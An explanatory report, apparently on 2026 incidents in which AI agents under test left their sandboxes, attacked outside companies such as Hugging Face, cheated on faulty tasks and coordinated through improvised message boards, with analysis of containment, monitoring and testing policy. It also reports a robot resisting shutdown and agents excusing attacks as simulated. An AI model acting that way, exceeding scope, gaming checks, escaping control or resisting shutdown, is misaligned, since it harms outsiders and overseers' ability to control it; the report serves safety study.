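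Results are mixed on whether more capable models misbehave more often. Souly and colleagues found a rising rate over three OpenAI releases. In its cheating study, AISI found no correlation with capability across developers and attributed the differences largely to training. Some of the newest and strongest models cheat least in Gray Swan's results, so a higher rate isn't an inevitable result of greater capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8% in those results, while GPT-6 Astra's was 29% in AISI's simulations. The two models are closely related and were tested about two months apart. OpenAI may have improved its training in between, but the tasks differ too much for the two figures to show whether it did.

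### Rare events over many runs

A rate that looks negligible in a test can matter a great deal to a developer that runs agents by the thousand. Suppose each run has a probability *p* of a serious violation, and no run affects another. The chance that a single run stays within bounds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* runs do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one violation is therefore:

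1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of a violation in each run is *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one in *n* = 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The operator should expect about ten violations, and the chance of at least one passes 50% after 693 runs. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 runs, *p* would have to be at most about one in a million.

The 0.1% is an illustration. None of these studies estimates the rate of serious violations in normal use, and they are too small to measure a very low rate. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs, that limit is about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. Li and colleagues did 7,224 runs, but only about 220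 for each of the 33 combinations of model, software and instructions.

### When runs are not independent

The formula fails when runs share a cause. For example, the four Anthropic runs that broke into the same company all came from one exercise, which gave every agent the same incentive to go out of bounds. In the extreme case, *p* = 0.1% could mean a 0.1% chance that a shared fault sends all 10,000 runs out of bounds and a 99.9% chance that none goes wrong. The formula would then greatly overstate the chance of at least one violation, and it would not show that any violation would involve all 10,000 runs.

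When agents can read one another's work, one violation makes the next more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to fool the test could pass it. Their instructions forbade such code. Working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

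Suppose the 10,000 agents are divided into 100 teams of 100. Each agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating unprompted, and once one does, 94% of its teammates see the cheat and copy it. On average, about 9.5 teams would contain a first cheat, and the expected number of cheating agents would rise from 10 to roughly 900. The chance that at least one agent cheats would remain 99.995%, because the first cheat in each team still arises independently.

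Real teams would rarely be this uniform. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

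Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat too. They may have copied it because it showed them a method, even if it was marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

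These were programming tasks with a planted fault, which are very different from breaking into a company. But the pattern resembles how agents rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face once one agent on the message board had made progress. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this pattern.

### What the tests can miss

A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Souly and colleagues saw signs that this suspicion can make behavior worse. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, apparently more often than the two older models did, and sometimes gave that possibility as its reason for attacking. Part of the rise from 6% to 29% may therefore reflect a better ability to recognize simulations rather than a greater readiness to do harm.

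Suspicion that the targets were simulated is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In one run it declared a string fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. As with Mythos 5, the suspicion may have served as an excuse. And an agent that attacks whenever it believes its target is simulated is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong, as Anthropic's models were.

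The choice of scenarios can raise the measured rate. The 29% comes from situations that AISI had a model write to elicit this kind of attack, and the 26 of 50 comes from the ten most provocative scenarios. Other features of the test lower the rate. Many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open a fake account, and it might have gone further with more time. AISI was also looking for only one kind of attack, and an agent could misbehave in ways that no scenario covered.

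Detection is another weak point. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and so plants shortcuts that are recorded automatically when an agent takes them. This makes the count more dependable for the planted shortcuts, but it misses any that nobody anticipated, such as the use of OpenAI's package service as a message board.

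AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's classifiers, which it expects would have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI's own comparison with its product setup also suggests this. The 29% figure is therefore closer to the risk of an attack when an evaluator gives the unprotected model a nearly hopeless task and internet access than to the risk that GPT-6 Astra will attack someone during ordinary use.

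## Were these incidents engineering failures or a loss of control?

Researchers have found that adding one sentence, or changing the software around a model, can cut misbehaviour to a small fraction of its earlier rate. Some people conclude that operators could have prevented the incidents of 2026 by building and running their tests properly. Others reply that an agent is unreliable if it stays within its limits only under the right conditions. The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about which events matter and what will happen next.

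### The case for poor engineering

O'Brien (2026) writes in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, a TechRadar opinion article, that the recent breakouts reveal "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Industry analysts at Futurum Group call the attack on Hugging Face "a containment failure of OpenAI's own making" in *So This Is How AIs Attack*.

OpenAI gave its models a hacking test, switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* faults OpenAI for trusting the sandbox while pushing models to defeat obstacles. It also criticises the test itself, arguing that a test encourages models to look for unintended routes if its scorer rewards results and never penalises breaking limits.

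The isolation was also incomplete. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and argues that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where operators often "air gap" a system by physically cutting it off from the internet.

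A detail in OpenAI's technical report supports her. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package service, which OpenAI had built into the barrier as an exception.

Other lapses were more ordinary. Many agents shared one login, and staff let a run continue after an alert. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company did not monitor its evaluation system by default. By 19 July, earlier agents had left key material in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in. That day, agents took over a machine through an already public Linux flaw.

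Academics have also criticised OpenAI's oversight. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard is surprised that OpenAI had only recently begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois as saying that OpenAI assessed the risk once, at the start, although an agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task.

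The other incidents can be explained in similar ways. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed.

Operators also had fair warning that models cheat when they cannot win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to beat a much stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs. Ward writes that "nothing malfunctioned", since the models pursued the objective they were given.

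### The suspicion that the disclosures were publicity

Some critics also question the companies' motives. A developer that announces its model has broken into another company is also advertising how powerful the model is. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a "public stunt". In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, calls Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move" made in response to the attention OpenAI had received.

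This doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI's Lab Leak* points out that the first public account came from the victim. Hugging Face had also gone to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. JFrog later fixed real flaws in its software.

The other disclosures don't look much like a campaign either. AISI doesn't sell models, and it revealed its own mistakes in its report. Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper reported it. Anthropic later withdrew its most flattering explanation and added an incident it had missed.

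Kolochenko also claims that poor training data is making new models "dumber", and that cheating is a sign of this. But OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in commercial software, which is hard to reconcile with declining ability.

Publicity may still have influenced how the companies described the events. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. A company that discloses voluntarily can choose the timing, the emphasis and much of the wording. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which directs attention to AI in general and away from the alerts its own staff missed. Readers have good reason to be more cautious about a company's interpretation than about intrusions that the victims recorded independently.

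### The case for a loss of control

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, agrees that OpenAI should have contained its agents. He told Booth he worries about what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain the present ones.

People who share this worry point out that the agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested and validated. The agents got through by combining flaws nobody had known about. The anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to fix the holes. "It's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do," the employee said.

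The agents' instructions also set limits. METR found that they clearly restricted each agent to one named weakness in its target. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. The summary of *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) says that "nobody told them not to" hack a company, but the article appeared on 3 August, before METR had described the instructions.

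TechRadar's article claims that models escape because "they are designed to do exactly that". This is true only in the loose sense that OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit flaws. As METR understands it, OpenAI had neither built the internal research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour nor trained it to comply with every request.

The behaviour returned after OpenAI repaired the package service in early July, and agents were online again within hours of the next runs. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. The search for an answer key therefore doesn't explain why they continued.

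In February 2026, Jeffrey Ladish's group, Palisade Research, reported that a robot controlled by a language model had resisted being shut down. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it. The experiment preceded the July incidents and involved a very different task, so it supports only the general point that telling a model about a limit does not guarantee that it will obey.

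Some experts hold parts of both views. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the world. He also said that the test itself was "totally normal" and that the industry had run such tests for years. But in his view, the models are now capable enough for a failed test to do real damage.

The chess results mean that OpenAI should have expected cheating. That predictability isn't reassuring, because the results also suggest that cheating will recur wherever a capable agent faces a task it can't complete and an operator overlooks a way round it.

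### Rogue, escape and control

Part of the dispute is over what "rogue" means. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had "not gone rogue", meaning that it was still doing its task, though by cheating. Hobbhahn told the same magazine that it was "definitely rogue", meaning that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither thinks that the agent had developed malicious goals.

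They do disagree on one factual question, whether the agent stayed within its instructions. Woodward says the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", whereas Hobbhahn says hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. METR's account of the instructions supports Hobbhahn.

"Out of scope" is a more precise term. It comes from professional security testing, where a client lists the systems that a tester may attack. Potter uses it in the title of *The OpenAI agents didn't go rogue. They went out of scope, together*. The term implies nothing about motive, and it applies whether or not there was a barrier to get past.

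The word "escape" is a bigger problem because it can misstate the facts. The same TechRadar article says that Claude "escaped a sandbox that wasn't properly sealed", but Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Scientific American is more careful, noting that AISI's agents did not break out of their sandboxes. OpenAI's models did leave their confinement, but Dillingham writes in *Control Failure* that they "were not trying to escape" and had to leave to reach their goal.

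OpenAI lost control of its agents in the narrow sense of the term but not in the strong sense, because it could still shut them down. Millar (2026) writes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that OpenAI "admitted it had lost control" of a model. OpenAI's own wording is more guarded, saying that today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" and that future ones could allow for "real loss of control".

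A graded scale avoids some of this confusion. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, places the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. It describes the models as having broken through "the boundaries" they were meant to stay within. In AISI's case, this is accurate only if an expectation that nobody had written down or enforced counts as a boundary.

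### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The two explanations also imply different answers about what would have had to change to protect Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun the events of July to test these answers, but the records make some more plausible than others.

If every ExploitGym task had been solvable, the agent that founded the main message board would have had much less reason to ask for help. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board. If the number of agents had fallen by the same proportion, about 84 of the 1,200 would have remained, though this is a rough guess because the 93% is a share of tasks, not agents. A smaller board might still have formed, since 53 agents were enough to get the original going in its first three hours, but an attack by hundreds of agents would have been much less likely.

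Removing the impossible tasks in advance would have been hard, because an evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's abilities must include tasks that no model has yet solved. OpenAI could more easily have let agents report that a task was impossible and stop. Its blog post describes the tasks as lacking a "safe exit".

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer mattered too. If they had known that their calculated flags would pass, many would probably have submitted them on the first night and stopped running. Hugging Face might have been spared, but OpenAI would have recorded many false passes and might not have noticed the cheating.

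OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used in June, but agents found others in the rebuilt service. They then exploited further unknown flaws on 9 and 13 July, so fixing any single flaw would probably have made little difference.

Removing the package service would have been far more effective, because the direct route to the internet was already blocked and the agents' known ways out all relied on that service. OpenAI removed it on 20 July and at first cut off all outgoing connections from these environments. Doing this earlier would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have made many tasks harder or impossible to run.

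However, it would not have stopped every misuse of Hugging Face, because the agents that misused the site in May used a web connection that OpenAI had allowed. The July attack would have failed or taken a different course if Hugging Face's users had kept their tokens private, or if its systems had not contained unknown flaws. Few people name the exposed tokens or the flaws as the cause, because Hugging Face did not launch the agents.

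If an alert had led someone to stop the run on 27 June, those agents would have lost their administrator access a week earlier. But this might not have prevented the July attack, which began with new runs on a clean copy of the service. To prevent that, staff would have needed to recognise that agents were communicating and change how later tests worked.

The warning in late May was perhaps the more valuable one, because the internal research model's training overlapped with the first message board and internet route. If staff had closed both then, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use them. Nobody knows how much this would have changed its later behaviour.

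OpenAI estimates that its current system for live monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since it is based on the monitor OpenAI had after the attack. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, they would have had time to protect Hugging Face, but if they had responded as they did on 27 June, they would not have stopped the agents.

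Earlier monitoring might not have protected everyone, because agents broke into the rented computer on Modal on the morning of 9 July, almost two days before they obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials.

If every agent had respected the limits of its task, the flaws in the package service would have done no harm. The AISI test gives some idea of how much the model matters, because seven models had the same open internet access. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, while five other models never did in 44 runs between them. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would put all nine incidents in Mythos 5's runs about once in 900 times. However, the runs were not fully independent, and some of the other models may have stayed within bounds because they lacked the skill to go beyond them.

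A large improvement in behaviour might still not have prevented a breach. If the hundredfold cut that OpenAI measured with its product setup had reduced the number of attackers by the same factor, about 7 of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents could hardly have spread through Hugging Face as hundreds did, but a single agent found the 14 working tokens and made the first breach.

Obedience is also not enough when the operator is wrong. Anthropic's instructions wrongly described everything as simulated, so a model that simply followed them could still have attacked a real company. To avoid this, it would have had to notice the evidence that its operator was mistaken and then stop.

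Normal safeguards are also a poor comparison. OpenAI says its product classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, so turning them on might have prevented the attack but would also have made the test impossible.

### Why naming one cause is a choice

Suppose that harm requires an open route, an agent that will use it and an operator that fails to stop it in time. Removing any one of the three would prevent the harm, so each is a cause in the ordinary sense, but that alone doesn't make any of them more important than the others.

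People therefore choose which cause to emphasize, often based on what they can change. A company's security team can't retrain a model, so it will look at networks and passwords. Researchers who train models will look at rewards. The title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's response. Forrester's analysts blame the combination of reduced refusals and failed containment, but also say that the models "did not wander into Hugging Face by accident".

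Comparing incidents helps to rule out some candidates. A factor that was missing from one incident can't be necessary for all of them.

| Factor | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to outsiders | Opened by agents through unknown flaws | Opened on purpose | Left open by mistake |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the named weakness | None for the internet | None on where to look for the flag |
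| Tasks impossible as set | Many | Some appeared so because of a faulty prompt | Not a general feature |
| Messages between agents | Over 70,000 | Some, on a public site | None found |
| How the operator found out | An alert about later activity | General security monitoring | Searches of old transcripts |

In all three columns, an agent could reach real targets, it attacked them, and nobody was watching it closely enough to stop it at once. Neither an unknown flaw nor communication between agents was necessary for an agent to attack outsiders. The engineering explanation accounts for the access and the inadequate monitoring, but not for why the agents attacked or why some models with the same access did not.

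If a faulty package service caused the incidents, OpenAI can fix it and resume testing, but if the cause is how the model behaves, the model remains a risk wherever else it runs.

### How rare was the confluence?

OpenAI takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that the models misbehaved but attributes this to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, which suggests that the circumstances are unlikely to recur.

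The three conditions were related, which made them more likely to coincide than if they had been independent. If each occurred independently in 10% of large tests, all three would coincide in one test in 1,000. But OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent and had chosen a test with impossible tasks, so two of the three were in place from the start. Persistent agents with impossible tasks then searched for help and found one another. If this happened in half of such tests, all three conditions would coincide in half of them. These percentages are invented to illustrate the difference.

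The record also suggests that message boards were not rare. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. METR read the transcript of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access on 26 June, and found that it had also come across a board then. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, describes at least six channels that agents set up in the July incident: the main board, another board five hours earlier, two more in the same package service, and at least two meeting places on the open internet.

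METR adds in a footnote that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. It cites one well-documented case, AISI's test, in which agents used GitHub this way. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the July behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, so the footnote draws on METR's knowledge of such incidents rather than a systematic search.

Other reports point the same way but are harder to assess. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents went against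 what their users wanted, got out of a test or falsified results. That is too many to be a one-off, but the count doesn't show how often such incidents happen, and it includes false results as well as actual breakouts.

OpenAI may still be right that the attack as a whole was unusual. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation. It also found that agents rarely improvised ways to communicate during training. But a developer running tens of thousands of agents will see rare behaviour regularly, and one agent's message on a shared service can reach hundreds of others.

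### What would separate the two views

If the incidents were mainly engineering failures, they should stop once operators fix containment, and any later ones should be traceable to a known fault that someone left unfixed. If the deeper problem is how the models behave, we should expect agents to keep probing their limits after the repairs and sometimes escape by new routes. We should also expect them to cross limits in ordinary work, where safeguards are on and nobody has asked them to hack.

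The July repair looks like an early test of the two views, and its result favours the second, because agents were soon back on the internet by a different route. Those who blame the engineering can fairly answer that OpenAI had patched the package service when it should have removed it, so containment had not really been fixed.

If every escape is treated as proof that containment was inadequate, no escape could count against the engineering view. Its supporters can avoid this problem by defining adequate containment in advance. For Khlaaf and Saxe, it might be a test environment with no connection to the outside world. Repeated escapes from environments that met such a standard would seriously weaken the engineering explanation, but none of the known cases comes close to that.

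The opposing view also needs a test it could fail. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough". Nobody can refute that today because it concerns future models. A more testable version would predict that successive models will break out of the same containment more often unless developers change how they train them.

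The number of new disclosures can't show whether these incidents were engineering failures or a loss of control. OpenAI reported ten more incidents in September and October, but it had taken months to discover or disclose some of them. The useful date is when the agent acted, because an incident that happened before a repair can't show whether the repair worked. Reports could also fall because operators had stopped looking for incidents.

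Attempted escapes are better evidence of how agents behave than successful ones, because a strong barrier can stop every escape while agents keep trying to get through it. AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra measured attempts, which repairs to OpenAI's package service could not have reduced. Adding one clear sentence about scope, a small improvement in the test's design, prevented most of the attacks but not all of them, so both those who blame engineering and those who see a loss of control can cite the result.

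OpenAI has since changed its containment, monitoring and training together. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent another attack, but it makes the cause harder to identify. If its agents now stay within their limits, outsiders won't know whether the agents have stopped trying to exceed those limits or the barriers are blocking their attempts, unless OpenAI also publishes how often agents try.

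## How should dangerous capabilities be tested?

An evaluator can find out how well a model hacks only by letting it try. If the model's safeguards stay on, the score mostly measures how well they block it and shows little about what someone who bypassed them could do. If the evaluator turns them off, an agent that leaves the test environment can harm people who never agreed to take part. After July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had to decide how much realism to give up to protect outsiders.

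### Which safeguards a test has to lose

Evaluators can remove different safeguards to measure different risks. In the tests behind its July disclosures, Anthropic removed the classifiers and monitoring that come with its products but kept each model's safety training. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. A test with every safeguard on measures the risk from the finished product, and a test without classifiers measures what a user who got past them could do. Testing a helpful-only model comes closest to measuring what a thief could do after stealing the model and training away its refusals.

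Some safeguards barely reduce a test's realism. For example, a monitor that ends a run when the agent contacts a machine outside the exercise doesn't affect an agent that stays inside it. AISI had no such monitor in July, and the lack of one did not improve its measurements. A classifier that blocks hacking commands, however, ruins a hacking test, because hacking is the task.

Anthropic has since built a system that checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

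### What the alternatives cost

An evaluator who wants to keep agents away from outsiders has four main options.

| Option | Cost in realism | Cost in speed or money | Remaining risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | Agents may suspect a simulation, and it has only the flaws its builders included | Building and running the replica | Low, if the replica is itself sealed off |
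| Approved destinations only | Agents can't search or download freely | Maintaining the list and handling exceptions | Flaws in an approved service, or misuse of it |
| Physical disconnection | No live websites or services | Separate hardware, with data carried in and out by hand | Mistakes by the people who carry the data |
| Not running the test | No measurement at all | Delayed releases, or safeguards based on guesswork | None from the test, but the model still runs elsewhere |

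A simulated internet is the only acceptable way to test some abilities. No evaluator should let an agent deceive a real programmer to find out whether it can, but a second AI model can play the programmer. But simulated results are harder to interpret. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise modelled on its own incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure.

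Limiting agents to a list of approved destinations keeps a test more realistic, but each destination is a possible way out. OpenAI's package service was in effect an approved destination. AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and a list that included GitHub for downloads would still have let them open accounts and post there. To prevent this, the network controls must distinguish downloading a file from publishing one, which takes more work than listing addresses.

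Physical disconnection, which Khlaaf recommends, gives the strongest protection against an agent that finds an unknown flaw. But a large model runs on many specialised processors, so a developer would have to set aside a separate group of them and copy the model onto it. Disconnecting would be harder for outside evaluators, because they normally reach a model over a network connection to its developer. Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators allow only that connection by default. They could disconnect completely only if the developer gave them the model or let them work on its premises.

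Cancelling the test protects outsiders only from that test. OpenAI's agents were already misusing the package service in May, during training on office and science tasks. Skipping ExploitGym would have left those agents running, and OpenAI would have had to design the public product's protections without knowing what the model could do. In an early political reaction, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for "regular mandatory independent safety testing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).

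A temporary halt is easier to justify. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and did not automatically allow lower-risk hacking tests to restart. Anthropic had resumed its tests by 31 August, after adding new protections.

Whether to give an agent internet access depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Most tasks that ask an agent to attack a given program don't need it, provided the evaluator installs the necessary packages beforehand. A live connection is hard to replace only when the evaluator is studying what an agent can do on the live internet, such as how well it can research a target. These tests are also the most dangerous to outsiders, so they should be rare and closely watched.

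Companies may still choose the cheaper option. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily, and calls this "the fundamental dilemma". The costs can be large. Anthropic began a security drive in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new features. It admits that the drive overlooked its evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

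### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the wider group of computers. High-risk tests must not have any direct or indirect route to the open internet, although some can use a store of saved web pages. Other research work can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and adding controls to stop agents from changing their own network limits.

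Two layers of containment are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses 10% of escape attempts and the failures are independent, about 1% of attempts get past both. If both layers rely on the same faulty service, 10% still get through. In July, OpenAI had exempted its package service from its network controls, so a flaw in the service made those controls ineffective.

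AISI will now require teams to justify internet access for each test. It is extending to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block out-of-bounds actions as a test runs. AISI says containment should not depend on whether a model tries to cross its boundaries.

AISI and Anthropic have both added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. Capability tests also need tasks that no model has yet solved, which seems to conflict with these checks. Evaluators can resolve much of the conflict by requiring a reference solution from a human expert, which shows that the task is possible even if every model fails. But writing such solutions for hundreds of hacking tasks would be slow and expensive, and a test limited to tasks that experts can solve would not measure abilities beyond theirs.

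Faulty tasks also do harm in training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the version from before this training misbehaved less. When Anthropic audited its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

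Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators also require every prompt to state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. The limits must be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, as happened in Anthropic's incidents, the description becomes false but the instruction still applies. Adding such instructions takes almost no effort, and in AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra a single sentence about scope prevented most attacks.

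Before a test begins, evaluators should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox, preferably with that sandbox inside a second one and no internet access. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because evaluators may then run the real test thousands of times. If 300 attempts all fail, the chance of escape could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, which would mean about 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. The real test should produce fewer, since an agent told to escape will probably try harder than one working on another task. Even so, a few dozen failed attempts are weak evidence that a sandbox is safe for a large test.

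### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents that were using the package service to reach other systems, but advised that the run could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it because the alert was plainly not a false positive.

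The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. Agents were reading OpenAI's stored passwords and keys about two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, so a pause after half an hour would have come in time. That alert came from a cybersecurity tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor, so OpenAI would need to apply the same deadline to alerts from both.

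A response within half an hour can still be too slow to stop an agent from doing harm. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded the dataset that exposed Hugging Face's internal files, and by 05:04 the production credentials were on the message board. If the upload had been the first warning sign, a response that took the full 30 minutes would have come too late. Raftari's test for human oversight compares the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the run. If the agent is faster, a person can't prevent the harm, so the software must block the action automatically. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests if nobody answers a page.

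OpenAI is also building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once, chosen by the type of work, agent or task. In July, agents passed discoveries from run to run, so stopping one agent would have left its methods with the others. But stopping tests together makes false alarms more disruptive. If one run in 1,000 triggered a severe false alarm, a test with 20,000 runs would produce 20 of them, and any one that responders could not clear in time might halt the whole test. After enough needless halts, staff may start to clear alerts too readily, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

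### Have the changes worked?

There is little public evidence so far. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists the main outside check on OpenAI's changes. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned agents and, on 22 October, reported "a number of novel vulnerabilities". A similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March, had also found several. These results show one or two skilled people can find weaknesses in such systems within weeks. They don't show how often the monitoring would miss an agent in a real test, and OpenAI can repair weaknesses it knows about.

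Anthropic tested its new live monitors on behaviour like that in its past incidents and reports that they catch it reliably. This is a reasonable first check, but the company built the monitors after studying those incidents, so they could perform worse on unfamiliar behaviour. Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests for breakouts. It found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used.

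Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether OpenAI's new layers are independent, since that depends on details a company has good reason to keep private. A lack of new incidents would also be weak evidence, because developers have taken months to find some of the old ones.

### Why an acceptable set-up expires

Whether a test environment is safe depends on the agents inside it. A sandbox whose only weakness matched the two hardest levels of SandboxEscapeBench would have contained the first models tested but not Claude Mythos Preview.

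AISI's decision to allow open internet access became outdated in this way, and OpenAI writes that its own controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

The risk also depends on the number of runs. If each of 1,000 runs has a one in 100,000 chance of a breakout, an operator should expect 0.01 breakouts. If a new model is ten times as likely to break out and the operator runs ten times as many agents, the expected number rises to one. An approval should therefore specify the model, the number of runs and the maximum length of each run, as well as the environment, and it should lapse when any of these changes.

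Raftari proposes that each test run carry a signed list of permitted targets and actions, with an expiry date. Before each action, a separate program would check that the action and its target are on the list, that the estimated risk is below a set limit and that the authorisation has not expired. If any check failed, the program would block the action.

Raftari acknowledges that the proposal has not been tested. Some of its controls could also cost a lot or make tests less realistic. One of its suggested measures of overall safety multiplies the reliability of every layer, so adding a layer that is 90% reliable lowers the total. Multiplying makes sense for parts that must all work, but not for barriers that back one another up. Raftari's alternative, judging an environment by its weakest layer, has a similar flaw, because adding a layer weaker than the others also lowers the result.

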